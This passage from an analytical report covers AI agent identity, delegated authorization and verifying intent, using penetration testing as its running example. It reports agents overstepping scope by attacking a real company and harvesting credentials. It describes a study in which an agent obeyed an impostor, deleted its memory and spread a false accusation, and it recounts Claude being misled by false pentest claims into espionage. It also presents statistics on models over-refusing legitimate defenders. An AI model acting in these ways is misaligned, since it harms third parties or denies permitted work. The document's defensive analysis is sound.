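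Meta seems to have started signing requests from its Muse assistant, though it had not announced this. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security company DataDome noticed the signed requests starting about 12 October. Their number was still small.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), announced that its firewall would allow verified AI agents by default. This is convenient for a shop that wants customers but risky for a defender, because it treats evidence of identity as permission to enter. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the web's new identity checks to learning who is knocking without learning whether to open the door.

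Like the headers that bug bounty researchers add, the signature covers only web requests, not the commands an agent runs once it is inside a server.

### From the operator to the person behind the agent

When ChatGPT visits a shop, the signature identifies OpenAI but not the customer who sent the agent. Cloudflare argued in November 2026 that websites then bear the cost of disputed orders and abused passwords (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Cloudflare's interim answer is a hashed user ID, a code that stands for one user of a shared agent, so that a site can block one abusive customer without blocking everyone else. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take the problem to standards bodies, but did not name the members.

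In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single conversation, its own identifier. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up information about it. Such an identifier is more specific than a company's signature, which may cover millions of conversations.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, focuses on linking an agent to its user. The agent would carry three connected tokens, or digitally signed statements. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and one records which powers the user has given the agent. The design extends OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons, and OAuth, which lets a person give one app limited access to an account held with another. Website operators who accept Google sign-ins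 have already decided to trust Google. A recipient with no prior relationship to the issuer of an agent's tokens could check the signatures, but would still have to decide whether to trust the issuer.

Standards bodies are working on several overlapping designs. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has taken a proposal called AAuth as an input to its work (Flanagan, 2026, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*). A different proposal, also called AAuth, would extend OAuth. An IETF group is drafting an identity management system for AI. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has begun developing standards for trusted interactions with agents, according to *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*.

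The US standards institute, NIST, is planning a demonstration project. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed it in February and asked, among many other questions, how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. According to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), NIST received more than 600 formal responses, but the project was still only planned in November.

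NIST will start with agents that a company runs on its own systems and leave "external agents from untrusted sources" for later. That order is sensible because a company can issue identities to its own agents and enforce their use. But it doesn't yet address how an agent can prove its identity to an organization that doesn't know it. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure on which other controls depend, and note that no central authority governs agents on the open internet.

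| Work | What a successful check shows | Who vouches | Can a stranger check it? | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan's IDs for AI systems | Which instance this is, and the information attached to it | Whoever issues the ID | Yes, if the record is public and the stranger trusts the issuer | Research proposal |
| South's authenticated delegation | That a particular user gave a particular agent certain powers | The user and an identity provider | Only by relying on the same provider | Research proposal |
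| Web Bot Auth | Which web address published the key that signed the request | Whoever controls that address | Yes | Draft standard, in partial use by large companies |
| OpenID Foundation | Not settled; its existing standard identifies users | An identity provider, in the existing standard | Only by relying on the same provider | Competing drafts |
| FIDO Alliance | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Early standards work |
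| NIST project | Which agent this is within one company, and for whom it acts | The company | No, strangers are outside its initial scope | Planned demonstration |

### Passing authority along a chain

An agent that has received some authority may pass part of it to another agent. In a sound delegation chain, nobody can pass on more than they received. If A₀ is the set of actions that the first principal permits, and A₁, A₂ and so on are what each later holder receives, then

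A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

Suppose the shop hires Harbour to test its systems. The shop signs a statement that lets Harbour test twenty servers for a week without changing any data. Harbour signs a second statement that lets its supervisor agent test five of those servers until Wednesday. The supervisor signs a third that lets a worker agent test one server until noon. Each statement contains the public key of the party it authorizes.

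When the worker connects, the server checks the three signatures in order. It also confirms that no statement permits more than the one before it, and that the worker can sign with the last key. If the worker tries to change an employee's bank details, the server refuses because the shop's original ban still applies, even if the supervisor never told the worker about it.

The check works for things software can compare, such as server addresses and times, but it can't tell whether "do what you need to get in" is narrower than "test our security". As with the testers' letter in Iowa, valid signatures also don't show whether the first signer in the chain had the right to give permission.

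*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* describes a further difficulty when a chain crosses from one company to another. Fixed limits carry over, but an agent's estimate of how well an action matches its user's wishes does not, because the conversation behind it stays with the first company. The second company can take the estimate on faith, try to reconstruct it without the conversation, or ask for the evidence, which may expose the first company's private logs. The paper argues that a score without evidence is worse than no score if the recipient naively trusts it. That seems right, since a signed score looks as if somebody has checked it.

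Web Bot Auth doesn't offer chains of this kind. A request can carry several signatures, and one can cover another. But Meunier and Major specify that this shows only that the earlier signature was present, so it isn't evidence of delegation or consent.

### Proving which model is running

An attestation is a checkable statement about the agent, such as which model it runs or what permissions it has. Within a company, software can check where a program is running and how it started before issuing it a cryptographic identity. Booth and colleagues are considering SPIFFE, a framework for such identities, and SPIRE, which implements it.

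Strangers need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. Some processors can compute a fingerprint of the software they load and sign that fingerprint with a key that traces to the chip's manufacturer. A receiver who trusts the manufacturer can compare it with the fingerprint of an approved version. If Harbour promised that its agent's software would block outside addresses, and somebody removed the block from the software being fingerprinted, the fingerprints would no longer match.

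However, a matching fingerprint is weak evidence of good conduct. Nobody had tampered with Opus 4.7 when it attacked a real company, so an attestation of the model's identity would have been correct. The fingerprint covers what the machine loaded, but may not cover what the agent read afterwards, which might include an attacker's instructions. Most leading developers also keep their models' weights secret, so an outsider would have to compare the fingerprint with one the developer supplied.

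Attesting the restrictions around an agent may be more useful than attesting the model inside it, because nobody can predict what a large language model will do. A receiver can predict the effect of a restriction such as a proxy that drops all traffic to unlisted addresses.

### When the agent obeys an impostor

A valid signature can identify an agent's operator while somebody else is giving the agent orders. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues showed how easily this can happen. In February 2026 they gave six agents their own virtual machines, persistent memory and access to Discord, a chat service, and encouraged them to set up email accounts. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

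A researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of an AI agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent, Ash, noticed that the permanent user ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there and accepted the researcher as its owner. It followed the researcher's orders to delete the files that held its memory and instructions, change its name and give away administrative access.

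Another researcher later used the same trick to get Ash to spread a false accusation that a named person was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but an unrelated suspension blocked the post.

Two other agents resisted an impostor, but for a poor reason. A researcher posing as their owner, Andy, emailed them to say that a thief had taken over Andy's Discord account. The agents refused to believe the email and asked the Discord account for confirmation. Andy replied, "I am still me, your creator", which satisfied them. A thief in control of the account would have said the same. The agents also treated each other's agreement as confirmation, although both were relying on that one account.

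The study was designed to find failures, not to measure how common they are, and several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded. The setup also let untrusted people message agents directly, which the agent software's guidance advises against. But the one success shows that an agent that recognises its owner in one conversation may not do so in the next.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions. That would have stopped the impersonation by display name, but it would not stop someone who had stolen the owner's account. For dangerous orders, the owner could sign each message with a key kept outside the chat service, and the agent's software could reject unsigned ones before the model read them. A website receiving Ash's requests could not have detected that someone else was giving the orders, because a signature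 from Ash's operator would have stayed valid throughout.

### Privacy and gatekeepers

An agent that signs its requests gives up some anonymity. Meunier and Major accept this, and write that their protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that doesn't want to identify itself. To limit the harm to individuals, they recommend keys that represent a company or a role instead of a person. But a site can't tell users apart by a shared key, which is why Cloudflare added its hashed ID. If a user's hashed ID were the same on every site, sites could combine their records to track that person across the web. Using a different ID for each site would make this harder and still let a site block a repeat offender.

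Cloudflare has described a more general conflict, summarised in sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), in which a system can have only two of three properties: decentralised, anonymous and accountable. If anyone can join a system without a central authority and without revealing who they are, someone who gets blocked can join again. For a covert penetration test, the operator can disclose the agent's identity only to the few people who know about the test.

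Critics also worry that a few large companies will decide which agents count as reputable. The website Agent Community objects that Cloudflare's programme for recognised agents is "centralized and curated". Operators have to apply, comply with its policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare delists them if they become inactive. An independent tester who sends a few hundred requests to one client might never qualify.

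The protocol itself requires none of this. Anyone with a website can publish a key, and a shop can check it without asking Cloudflare. The format in IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) would also let an operator publish an agent's purpose and expected request rate, though a signature doesn't show that the stated purpose is true. The objection still matters because many websites will leave the decision to the company that filters their traffic. Montti (2026) reports in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* that Google, Shopify and browser makers are backing another Cloudflare protocol for trust in agents. Wide support makes a standard more useful, but it does little for operators who can't get onto the accepted list.

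Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender. That is roughly true while most honest requests are unsigned, but if nearly all honest agents start signing, a missing signature will be evidence against the sender. Agents already start at a disadvantage. Slides presented to the IETF about Google's reCAPTCHA bot detection described them as "guilty by association" because security systems have long linked automation with abuse.

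### Stolen keys and agents that don't sign

Anyone who steals a private key can sign as its owner. Web Bot Auth has no way to announce that a key is no longer valid, so the owner can only remove it from the key file and wait for websites to refresh their copies. If a website copies the file at 11:59 a.m. and keeps it for 24 hours, and the owner removes a stolen key at noon, the thief can keep fooling that website for nearly a day. Storing copies for less time reduces the danger but requires more lookups.

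If a signature covers only the website's domain, a thief who copies one signed request can reuse the signature for other pages on that website until it expires, even without the key. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. An agent can also sign the page address and the contents of the request, which leaves a thief much less to reuse.

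A testing agent shouldn't be able to read its own signing key, because several agents in the 2026 incidents collected any credentials they could find. The operator can keep the key in a separate gateway that signs only requests to addresses within the test. The agent then can't send validly signed requests outside the test, even if it wrongly concludes that the internet is a simulation.

Criminals can avoid identification by not signing, or by signing under a name they can throw away. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since the protocol is for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. An agent can also work inside a customer's ordinary browser, where a website may be unable to tell the two apart. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, therefore recommends safeguards on important actions, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person and a way to undo the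 result. These protect the service whether the agent is signed, unsigned or hijacked.

### What a name is good for

With a reliable name, a target knows whom to contact. If a signature had stayed with the agents' traffic, Hugging Face might have avoided most of its 11-day wait to learn who was responsible.

A name also lets the target block an operator's agents. A single rule against the operator's web address keeps working when the agents move between machines, as long as they keep signing their requests. But a rule against OpenAI's address would also block every ordinary customer using the same signed service, unless the site can tell users apart.

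Finally, a signature helps to establish liability. An operator can easily deny responsibility for a user-agent string, because anyone could have typed it. To disown a valid signature, it would have to explain how somebody else got its key or reused an old request. But the signed request may not show which customer gave the order, so the operator has to keep its own records.

None of this would have distinguished the harmful agents of 2026 from harmless ones. The agents that reached outsiders' systems between April and July belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, which are all reputable organisations. If the agents had signed all their requests, they could have passed every check and continued breaking in. A familiar name might even have made matters worse by reassuring the defenders, as it seems to have reassured OpenAI's own staff in June.

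## Can permission for a particular action be proved, and can intent?

An agent can have a valid identity and a genuine delegation from its principal and still lack permission for a particular action. Suppose a shop has hired Harbour, the invented security firm, to test its servers, and Harbour's agent is about to delete a backup. The agent can prove that it belongs to Harbour, and Harbour can prove that the shop hired the firm. But the shop may have ruled out deletions, or withdrawn its consent an hour ago.

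Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, write this as two failures of implication. For an agent A, a user U, a delegated power κ and a particular request q:

AuthN(A) ⇏ AuthZ(q)

Delegate(U, A, κ) ⇏ AuthZ(q)

Neither proof of identity (AuthN) nor a delegation establishes permission for the request (AuthZ). Permission can also depend on the machine involved, the conditions at the time and the version of the rules in force.

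### A proof about one request

The proposed remedy is a proof that the agent attaches to each request. The receiver sees a public statement, x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t), which contains the agent's public identifier, hashes of the request and the context, an identifier for the exact policy version, a number used only once, and the time. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The agent keeps w = (sk, ρ, attrs, q, c) private, which contains its secret key, a random number, its private attributes (a clearance level, for example), and the full request and context.

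The relation R(x, w) holds only if four conditions are all true.

| Condition | What it establishes | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit(sk, ρ) = id | The agent holds the secret behind its identifier | Another agent could reuse the proof |
| H(q) = h_q | The proof concerns this request | A proof made for a harmless request could cover a harmful one |
| H(c) = h_c | The proof concerns these conditions | A proof made for a practice server could serve for a live one |
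| P(attrs, q, c) = 1 | The policy allows the request | The proof would reveal nothing about permission |

The proof is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the receiver that some w satisfies the conditions without revealing anything else about w. A contractor's agent could show that its clearance is high enough without disclosing the level. The receiver must also check that n is new and t is recent, because the proof itself doesn't prevent someone from reusing it.

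The working prototype implements only part of the theory. It ties together the agent, a hash of its plan and one built-in policy, but leaves out the context and the policy's version. Over 20 runs on a desktop processor, preparing and making a proof took about 414 milliseconds on average, and checking it took 309. The proof was 805 bytes long. These times include starting the program for each measurement, so a service that stays running should be faster. Such delays would hardly matter to an agent that takes a few actions a minute. However, the measurements cover a single small policy and don't test how well the system resists attack. The cryptographic circuit has not been independently audited, and the security arguments are still informal sketches.

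A valid proof can also show that an action complies with a badly written policy. The proof doesn't ensure that the agent will do what it asked to do. The agent could get approval for one action and carry out another, or conditions could change before it acts. Secrecy makes this harder to prevent, since a gateway that has only the hash of a plan can't compare the plan with the agent's behaviour. The request can be hidden from an auditor, but not from the system that enforces the permission, which has to check the action itself.

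### Authority that lasts for one action

A company can close much of this gap on its own systems by never giving the agent lasting authority. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which an agent can only propose a change. Other software records the proposal, the current conditions, the relevant policies, the risk and the maximum authority that approval could grant. This record, called a Justification Proof, is a structured file, not a mathematical proof. Several separate checkers examine it. If enough approve, a broker issues a credential for that one action on that one resource, typically valid for five minutes when the action is destructive. Just before sending a command to shut down a server, for example, the broker would check again that no customers were using it.

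He and Yu ran 10,000 simulated requests through the system, 2,400 of them unsafe. It blocked every unsafe request or sent it for review, while a simpler policy check let 336 through. The average decision took 58 milliseconds. He and Yu also tried 300 times to change the action, target or time after approval. The broker refused every attempt, but when they kept the approval step and removed the narrow credential that enforced it, all 300 could go ahead.

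He and Yu acknowledge that the perfect scores show only that the software applied its rules to known kinds of failure. Checkers that share an outdated source of data can all approve the same mistake. The design also assumes that every action passes through the company's broker, but a stranger's agent arriving from the internet has no reason to use it.

### What "Verifiable Intent" verifies

Shopping agents do deal with strangers, and the payments industry has moved quickly to give them something to show. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), which the company developed with Google, is a draft standard for proving what a cardholder allowed an agent to buy. When the agent shops alone, the proof has three layers:

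1. The card provider signs a credential that links the cardholder to a key on their device. It lasts about a year.
2. The cardholder's device signs the limits on the purchase and the agent's public key. This lasts between a day and 30 days.
3. The agent signs the final purchase, in one part for the payment network and another for the merchant. These last about five minutes, and a shared hash ties them to the same order.

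Each party sees only the details it needs. The merchant can check that the purchase traces back to the cardholder, and nobody can raise the spending limit without invalidating a signature.

The specification's example is "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Software can check the amount, the payee and the merchant, but the specification treats the product's name, brand, colour and size as "informational context", which software doesn't enforce. An agent that bought a racket in the wrong size for $290 could therefore pass every check. In the standard's other mode, the cardholder approves the final basket and the agent just forwards it. This approval is much better evidence of what the cardholder wanted, but only because the cardholder makes the decision instead of the agent.

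Pablo Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, launched the standard by asking how anyone can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more" (Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). The standard works well for showing that an agent stayed within a spending limit or a list of shops, but it can't establish that the agent did exactly what it was asked to do.

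A purchase can also stay within its limits when circumstances have made it a bad idea. *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), an outside proposal to extend the standard, gives the example of a valid instruction to buy shares on an exchange that has halted trading. Under the proposal, an independent party would sign a statement about current conditions, and the purchase would stop if that statement was missing or unfavourable. The proposal also restates a sensible rule from the original standard that software must reject an open-ended authorization containing a limit it doesn't recognise.

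Google and Mastercard have contributed their work to the FIDO Alliance, whose technology chief, Nishant Kaushik, describes Verifiable Intent as evidence of what the user approved. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the body behind chip-card standards, is developing a way for card issuers and merchants to look up what a consumer authorized.

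All of this concerns authorization, despite the name. Other designs use "intent" just as loosely. In He and Yu's system, an "intent" is a proposed action, and a draft "Intent Token" submitted to the IETF governs what an agent "is authorized to DO". Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández are more careful and state that a commitment to a request isn't evidence of the agent's internal intent.

### A permission token for a penetration test

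A penetration tester needs the same kind of evidence for a different purpose. Here, the shop signs a token for Harbour's supervisor agent. The token was invented for this reference and is not an existing standard, though its parts are familiar. For example, a draft submitted to the IETF in September 2026 also combines an agent's scope, limits, period of validity and record of delegation.

| Field | Entry |
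|---|---|
| Signer | The shop, using a key it publishes on its own website |
| Holder | The public key of Harbour's supervisor agent |
| Hosts | Twenty internet addresses, written out in full |
| Methods | Scan; guess passwords, at most 100 times in total; exploit known flaws; read a planted marker file |
| Hours | 22:00 to 04:00 UTC, on the nights beginning 7 to 11 December 2026 |
| Stop contact | A staffed telephone number, and an address where software can send a stop order |
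| Passing on | To one further level of agents |
| Serial number | 4417 |
| Expiry | 04:00 UTC on 12 December 2026 |

Harbour sends all its agents' traffic through a gateway that the agents can't alter. For each action, the gateway goes through these checks and refuses at the first failure:

1. Find out who owns the machine at the destination, using records that the agent can't edit, and obtain that owner's public key.
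2. Confirm that this key produced the signature on the token.
3. Confirm, by the gateway's own clock, that the time is within the permitted hours and before the expiry.
4. Confirm that the serial number isn't on the shop's list of withdrawn tokens.
5. Confirm that the agent signed this exact action with the key named in the token.
6. Confirm that the action's one-time number is new and its timestamp recent.
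7. Compare the address and method with the token, and update any running total.
8. Record the action in a log that the agent can't change, then forward it.

The first check is the hardest to automate. A person at Harbour can do most of it before the test, as human testers already do, but the gateway should repeat it during the week because cloud companies reassign addresses between customers. For a rented server, the cloud company may also have to sign. In Iowa, this check would have required someone to settle who owned the courthouse before the testers set out.

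The gateway can't reliably recognise every forbidden method, so the test account should still have no power to change data, whatever the token permits.

Opus 4.7 would have failed the first two checks when it turned from its fictional target to a real company that had the same name but had signed nothing. If the exercise's organisers had carelessly written the token with a company name instead of numerical addresses, the name would have matched, and a simple list of allowed names would have let the agent through. The signature check would still have failed, because the organisers couldn't have published a key on the real company's website. The agent believed that taking part in an exercise amounted to permission, but the gateway doesn't take the agent's beliefs into account.

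A plain list of numerical addresses would also have stopped that attack, and it is much simpler. The owner's signature also protects against a mistake in the operator's list and gives outsiders something to check.

### Giving a worker less

Harbour's supervisor agent can sign a narrower token for a worker agent, perhaps one that allows only scanning, on one host, until 02:00. The gateway checks that this token is no broader than the supervisor's in any respect and names the same stop contact. The worker can't delegate any of its permissions, because the shop allowed only one level below the supervisor. These checks guard against limits weakening as successive agents rewrite the instructions, a problem that another draft submitted to the IETF calls "intent drift".

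If the supervisor gives each of ten workers permission for 100 password guesses, none of their tokens is broader than the shop's, but together they allow 1,000. To enforce a limit on the total, the gateway has to keep one count for all the workers. The *Payment Mandate* in AP2, Google's payment protocol, handles budgets this way, adding each new purchase to the sum of the earlier ones. If two gateways kept separate counts, the agents could use the full limit twice.

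### When someone steals, replays or withdraws a token

A thief who copies the token can't use it at the gateway without the agent's private key. If the thief records a signed action and sends it again, it fails the sixth check because the gateway has already seen its one-time number. If Harbour runs several gateways, each signed action should name its intended gateway, or a thief could replay it at another. *Agentic JWT* (2025) describes a prototype that blocked replayed, impersonated and out-of-scope requests with less than a millisecond of added delay.

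Stealing the private key as well is more serious, because the intruder can then show a valid token and a fresh signature to defenders who become suspicious. The key doesn't give the intruder any more access to the shop's servers, which don't require a token. To detect a stolen key, defenders should also check whether the action appears in the gateway's log. If it doesn't, someone other than Harbour's agent is using the key.

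When the shop withdraws a token, it adds the serial number to its public list. If the gateway fetches that list every five minutes, an agent as fast as those at Hugging Face could take about ten more actions before it stops. The gateway could fetch the list more often, or the shop could issue tokens that last a few minutes and withdraw one by not renewing it. An IETF draft combines public withdrawal lists with limits on how long a token lasts. If the gateway can't reach the list, it should refuse everything.

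Withdrawing a token doesn't close connections that are already open or remove programs the agent has left on a server. The gateway has to close those connections itself, and Harbour has to use its log to find and remove the programs. In an emergency, reaching the stop contact is faster than relying on a revocation list.

### Checking a covert test without seeing the plan

The shop's control team, the few people who know about a covert test, could give the defenders a sealed version of the plan in advance.

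Harbour writes the plan as separate lines, each giving a host, some methods and some hours. It adds a long random number to each line and hashes the result to get a fingerprint. It then hashes the fingerprints together in pairs until only one remains, called the root. Every Monday the control team sends the defenders either a root or, in weeks without a test, a random number of the same length, so the defenders can't tell from the delivery whether there is a test that week.

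Suppose the defenders notice a strange login on Wednesday night. They send its time, source and destination to the control team. If the login was Harbour's, the team returns the one line of the plan that covers it, with its random number and the fingerprints needed to recompute the root (ten for a plan of 1,024 lines). If the recomputed root matches Monday's, the line was in the plan before the login. The defenders learn that a test is under way, but nothing about the other 1,023 lines.

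The random numbers matter because plans are predictable. Without them, a defender could hash guesses such as "payroll server, password guessing, Wednesday night" until one matched. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's prototype publishes a plain hash of the plan, so a short plan could be guessed this way.

A matching line shows only that the plan allowed such a login. To show that Harbour made this one, the control team must also return the gateway's log entry for it. The gateway can send the control team a hash of each entry as it is recorded, so that Harbour can't invent one afterwards. A tester who went outside the plan then couldn't rewrite the plan or the log to cover the mistake.

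### Why nobody can confirm intent

Every check so far compares an action with a rule. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Gurpriya Bhatia and Clifford Neuman argue that intent cannot be checked this way. Software can predict whether a purchase will exceed a budget and afterwards confirm whether it did. It can also predict whether the purchase is what the user wanted, but afterwards it has nothing definite to compare that prediction with. The user's feedback is a poor substitute, because a user who likes the outcome may approve of an action they never asked for.

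They therefore object to the name "Verifiable Intent", though they accept that the cryptography is sound. A regulator could easily take the name to mean that somebody has solved a problem that is still open. They want systems to report two results separately: a pass or fail on the rules, and an estimate, clearly marked as uncertain, of how well the action fits the user's wishes.

The system still has to turn that estimate into a decision, and nobody has a good way to set the threshold. Developers can tune it to how often users accept the agent's actions, but that measures what users will tolerate. A strict threshold causes frequent requests for confirmation, which train people to click "yes" without reading.

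The estimate loses more of its meaning when it is sent to another company. Suppose a checker gives a high score to 95% of actions that match the user's wishes and to 5% of those that don't. In a company where 90% of actions match, a high score means a 99.4% chance of a match. Among unfamiliar agents whose actions match only 10% of the time, the same score from an equally good checker means a 67.9% chance. A receiver who sees only the score can't tell which figure applies, or whether a hostile sender made the score up. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a system should refuse to act on such a score if it can't assess it independently. That is right for a defender, who can treat the score as another claim by the sender.

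More fundamentally, this score wouldn't reassure a defender because it estimates whether an agent is doing what its user wants, while the defender needs to know what the user wants. An agent that faithfully obeys a criminal should get a perfect score, so a high score is not evidence that the user's intent is benign.

Bhatia and Neuman's argument rules out proof of intent, but people often make serious judgments about intent without proof, as prosecutors do under the US Justice Department's policy on good-faith research. A defender facing a live intrusion can make only a rougher estimate, so it would help if defenders had to rely on that estimate less.

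### Can limits stand in for intent?

If an agent can do less harm, the defender can stand down with less confidence, even without learning anything more about the agent's intent. In the earlier calculation, letting an attack through was 100 times as bad as blocking a test, so the defender needed 99.0% confidence to stand down. If the shop gives the agent an account so limited that an attack would be only twice as bad as blocking a test, the required confidence falls to 66.7%. If an attack would be a tenth as bad, it falls to about 9%.

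This works only if the target, or someone it trusts, enforces the limits. Harbour's gateway restrains Harbour's agents but not an intruder who claims to be one.

Bhatia and Neuman consider reversibility the most important limit, because it determines whether anyone can repair a mistake. They would demand more confidence before an action that nobody can undo. That is a good rule, but it can mislead people about which actions are safe. Read-only access leaves the server unchanged, but nobody can make an intruder forget a customer's medical history. Deleting a file can be easier to undo, because restoring it from a backup may take minutes.

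Stopping an agent can also do lasting harm. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent that pays a deposit on a flat, after which the letting agency demands the tenant's full bank history and biometric data. A security monitor correctly halts the process, but the tenant loses the deposit. They propose that the token should also authorize recovery steps. A testing token could likewise permit the removal of any test accounts the agent had created, even after the shop withdrew its other permissions. The gateway should remove the accounts, since the shop may no longer trust the agent. Bhatia and Neuman also hypothesize that easy recovery would tempt developers to weaken the checks that come first.

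Restraint comes closest to being evidence of intent, but it is much weaker evidence when limits are enforced. If an agent stays within scope because a gateway blocks everything else, that shows only that the gateway works. The requests the gateway blocked are more informative. Fifty attempts to reach a third party's server would be a good reason to stop the test, whether the agent was hostile or just confused. A record with no blocked requests is less informative, because a hostile agent that knew about the gateway wouldn't try.

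Narrow, reversible permissions can therefore substitute for proof of intent when the worst permitted outcome is tolerable. A useful penetration test often can't be made that safe. A hundred permitted password guesses could lock staff out of their accounts, and a permitted exploit could crash a server. The planted marker may sit beside real customer records that the agent can read on the way. The shop's consent doesn't make that exposure harmless to the customers, who signed nothing. The person who signed for the shop could also be dishonest and use the "test" to read colleagues' email.

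A dishonest tester can also do harm after the test. If Harbour's agent finds ten flaws, Harbour could report nine and sell the tenth to a criminal. The gateway would have approved every action that uncovered the tenth flaw, because each was within scope.

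## How should an AI model treat a user who says that an attack is authorized?

A language model usually can't verify a user's claim that an attack is authorized. A gateway can check the owner's signature before it lets an agent act, but the model has to decide from the text alone whether to help. It may help an attacker who lied or refuse a defender who told the truth, and AI systems made both mistakes within ten months.

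### A false claim that worked

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes this activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that was attacking about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. The operators got Claude to carry out 80 to 90% of the hands-on work by posing as employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests.

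The attackers could easily tell this story, and Claude couldn't check it. Their conduct eventually exposed them, because the sustained attack triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them.

Another attacker told Claude that an attack on Mexico's federal tax authority was part of a bug bounty. Claude balked when the attacker added instructions to delete logs and command history, which it called "red flags" (Claims Journal, 2026). This was a good inference, because real testers keep careful logs. But Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Claude eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic banned the accounts involved in this case too.

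### Real defenders who were refused

Safeguards can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face's staff found while investigating the July 2026 intrusion. When they sent the attacker's recorded commands to commercial models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, so the credentials in the logs never left the company. The model helped them do in hours what would usually take days.

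Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, complained to Forlini (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026) that responders need tools that don't refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged in the middle of an incident. Delangue has an interest in this argument because his business depends on open models, but other defenders have had similar trouble. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that many of them were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

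David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. I think the espionage campaign is a fairly good reason for such limits, and Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Hugging Face did not say whether its staff had explained who they were. An explanation might not have helped, because a hosted model can have two separate barriers. OpenAI distinguishes safety systems that block, slow or reroute a request from refusals by the model itself. An explanation that would have prevented a refusal makes no difference if a safety system has already blocked the request.

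### Does it help to say that the work is authorized?

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when the claim is true. Its 2,390 requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 12.2% of them overall. The rate was much higher for some of the most useful work, at 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for making systems harder to attack.

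Some students had mentioned that they were on the defending team or that the competition was sanctioned. The models refused those students more often.

| Requests compared | Refused with a statement of authorization | Refused without one |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Requests containing security-sensitive words, such as "exploit" | 50.0% | 28.7% |
| The same tasks, before and after rewriting to remove the statement | 21.8% | 13.7% |

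Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A justification may alert the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that attackers often pretend to be researchers.

The evidence that the statement itself did harm is weaker than it looks in the table. Students may have been more likely to justify a request that already sounded alarming, in which case the models might have refused it anyway. The rewriting experiment was meant to rule this out, but Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting refused requests and don't report retrying the original wording. Models' answers vary, so a few refusals would probably have disappeared on a second attempt. In the one example they print, the rewrite also changed the purpose of the work from training a team to improving the writers' own skills.

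The samples are also small. Judging from the published percentages, little more than a hundred of the requests included a statement of authorization, and the 50.0% figure comes from only about ten.

Software identified the refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable to". In a sample of 200 answers, it counted 50% as refusals and human readers counted 35%, so the true rates are probably lower than those in the table. The comparisons could still be right if the software made similar mistakes with and without the statement.

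Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict refusals, scoring each method from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). A method that checked only for sensitive words and statements of authorization scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted mostly to how closely a request resembled an attack. Telling these models truthfully that a request was authorized probably didn't help, and it may have hurt.

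### Why did other models almost never refuse?

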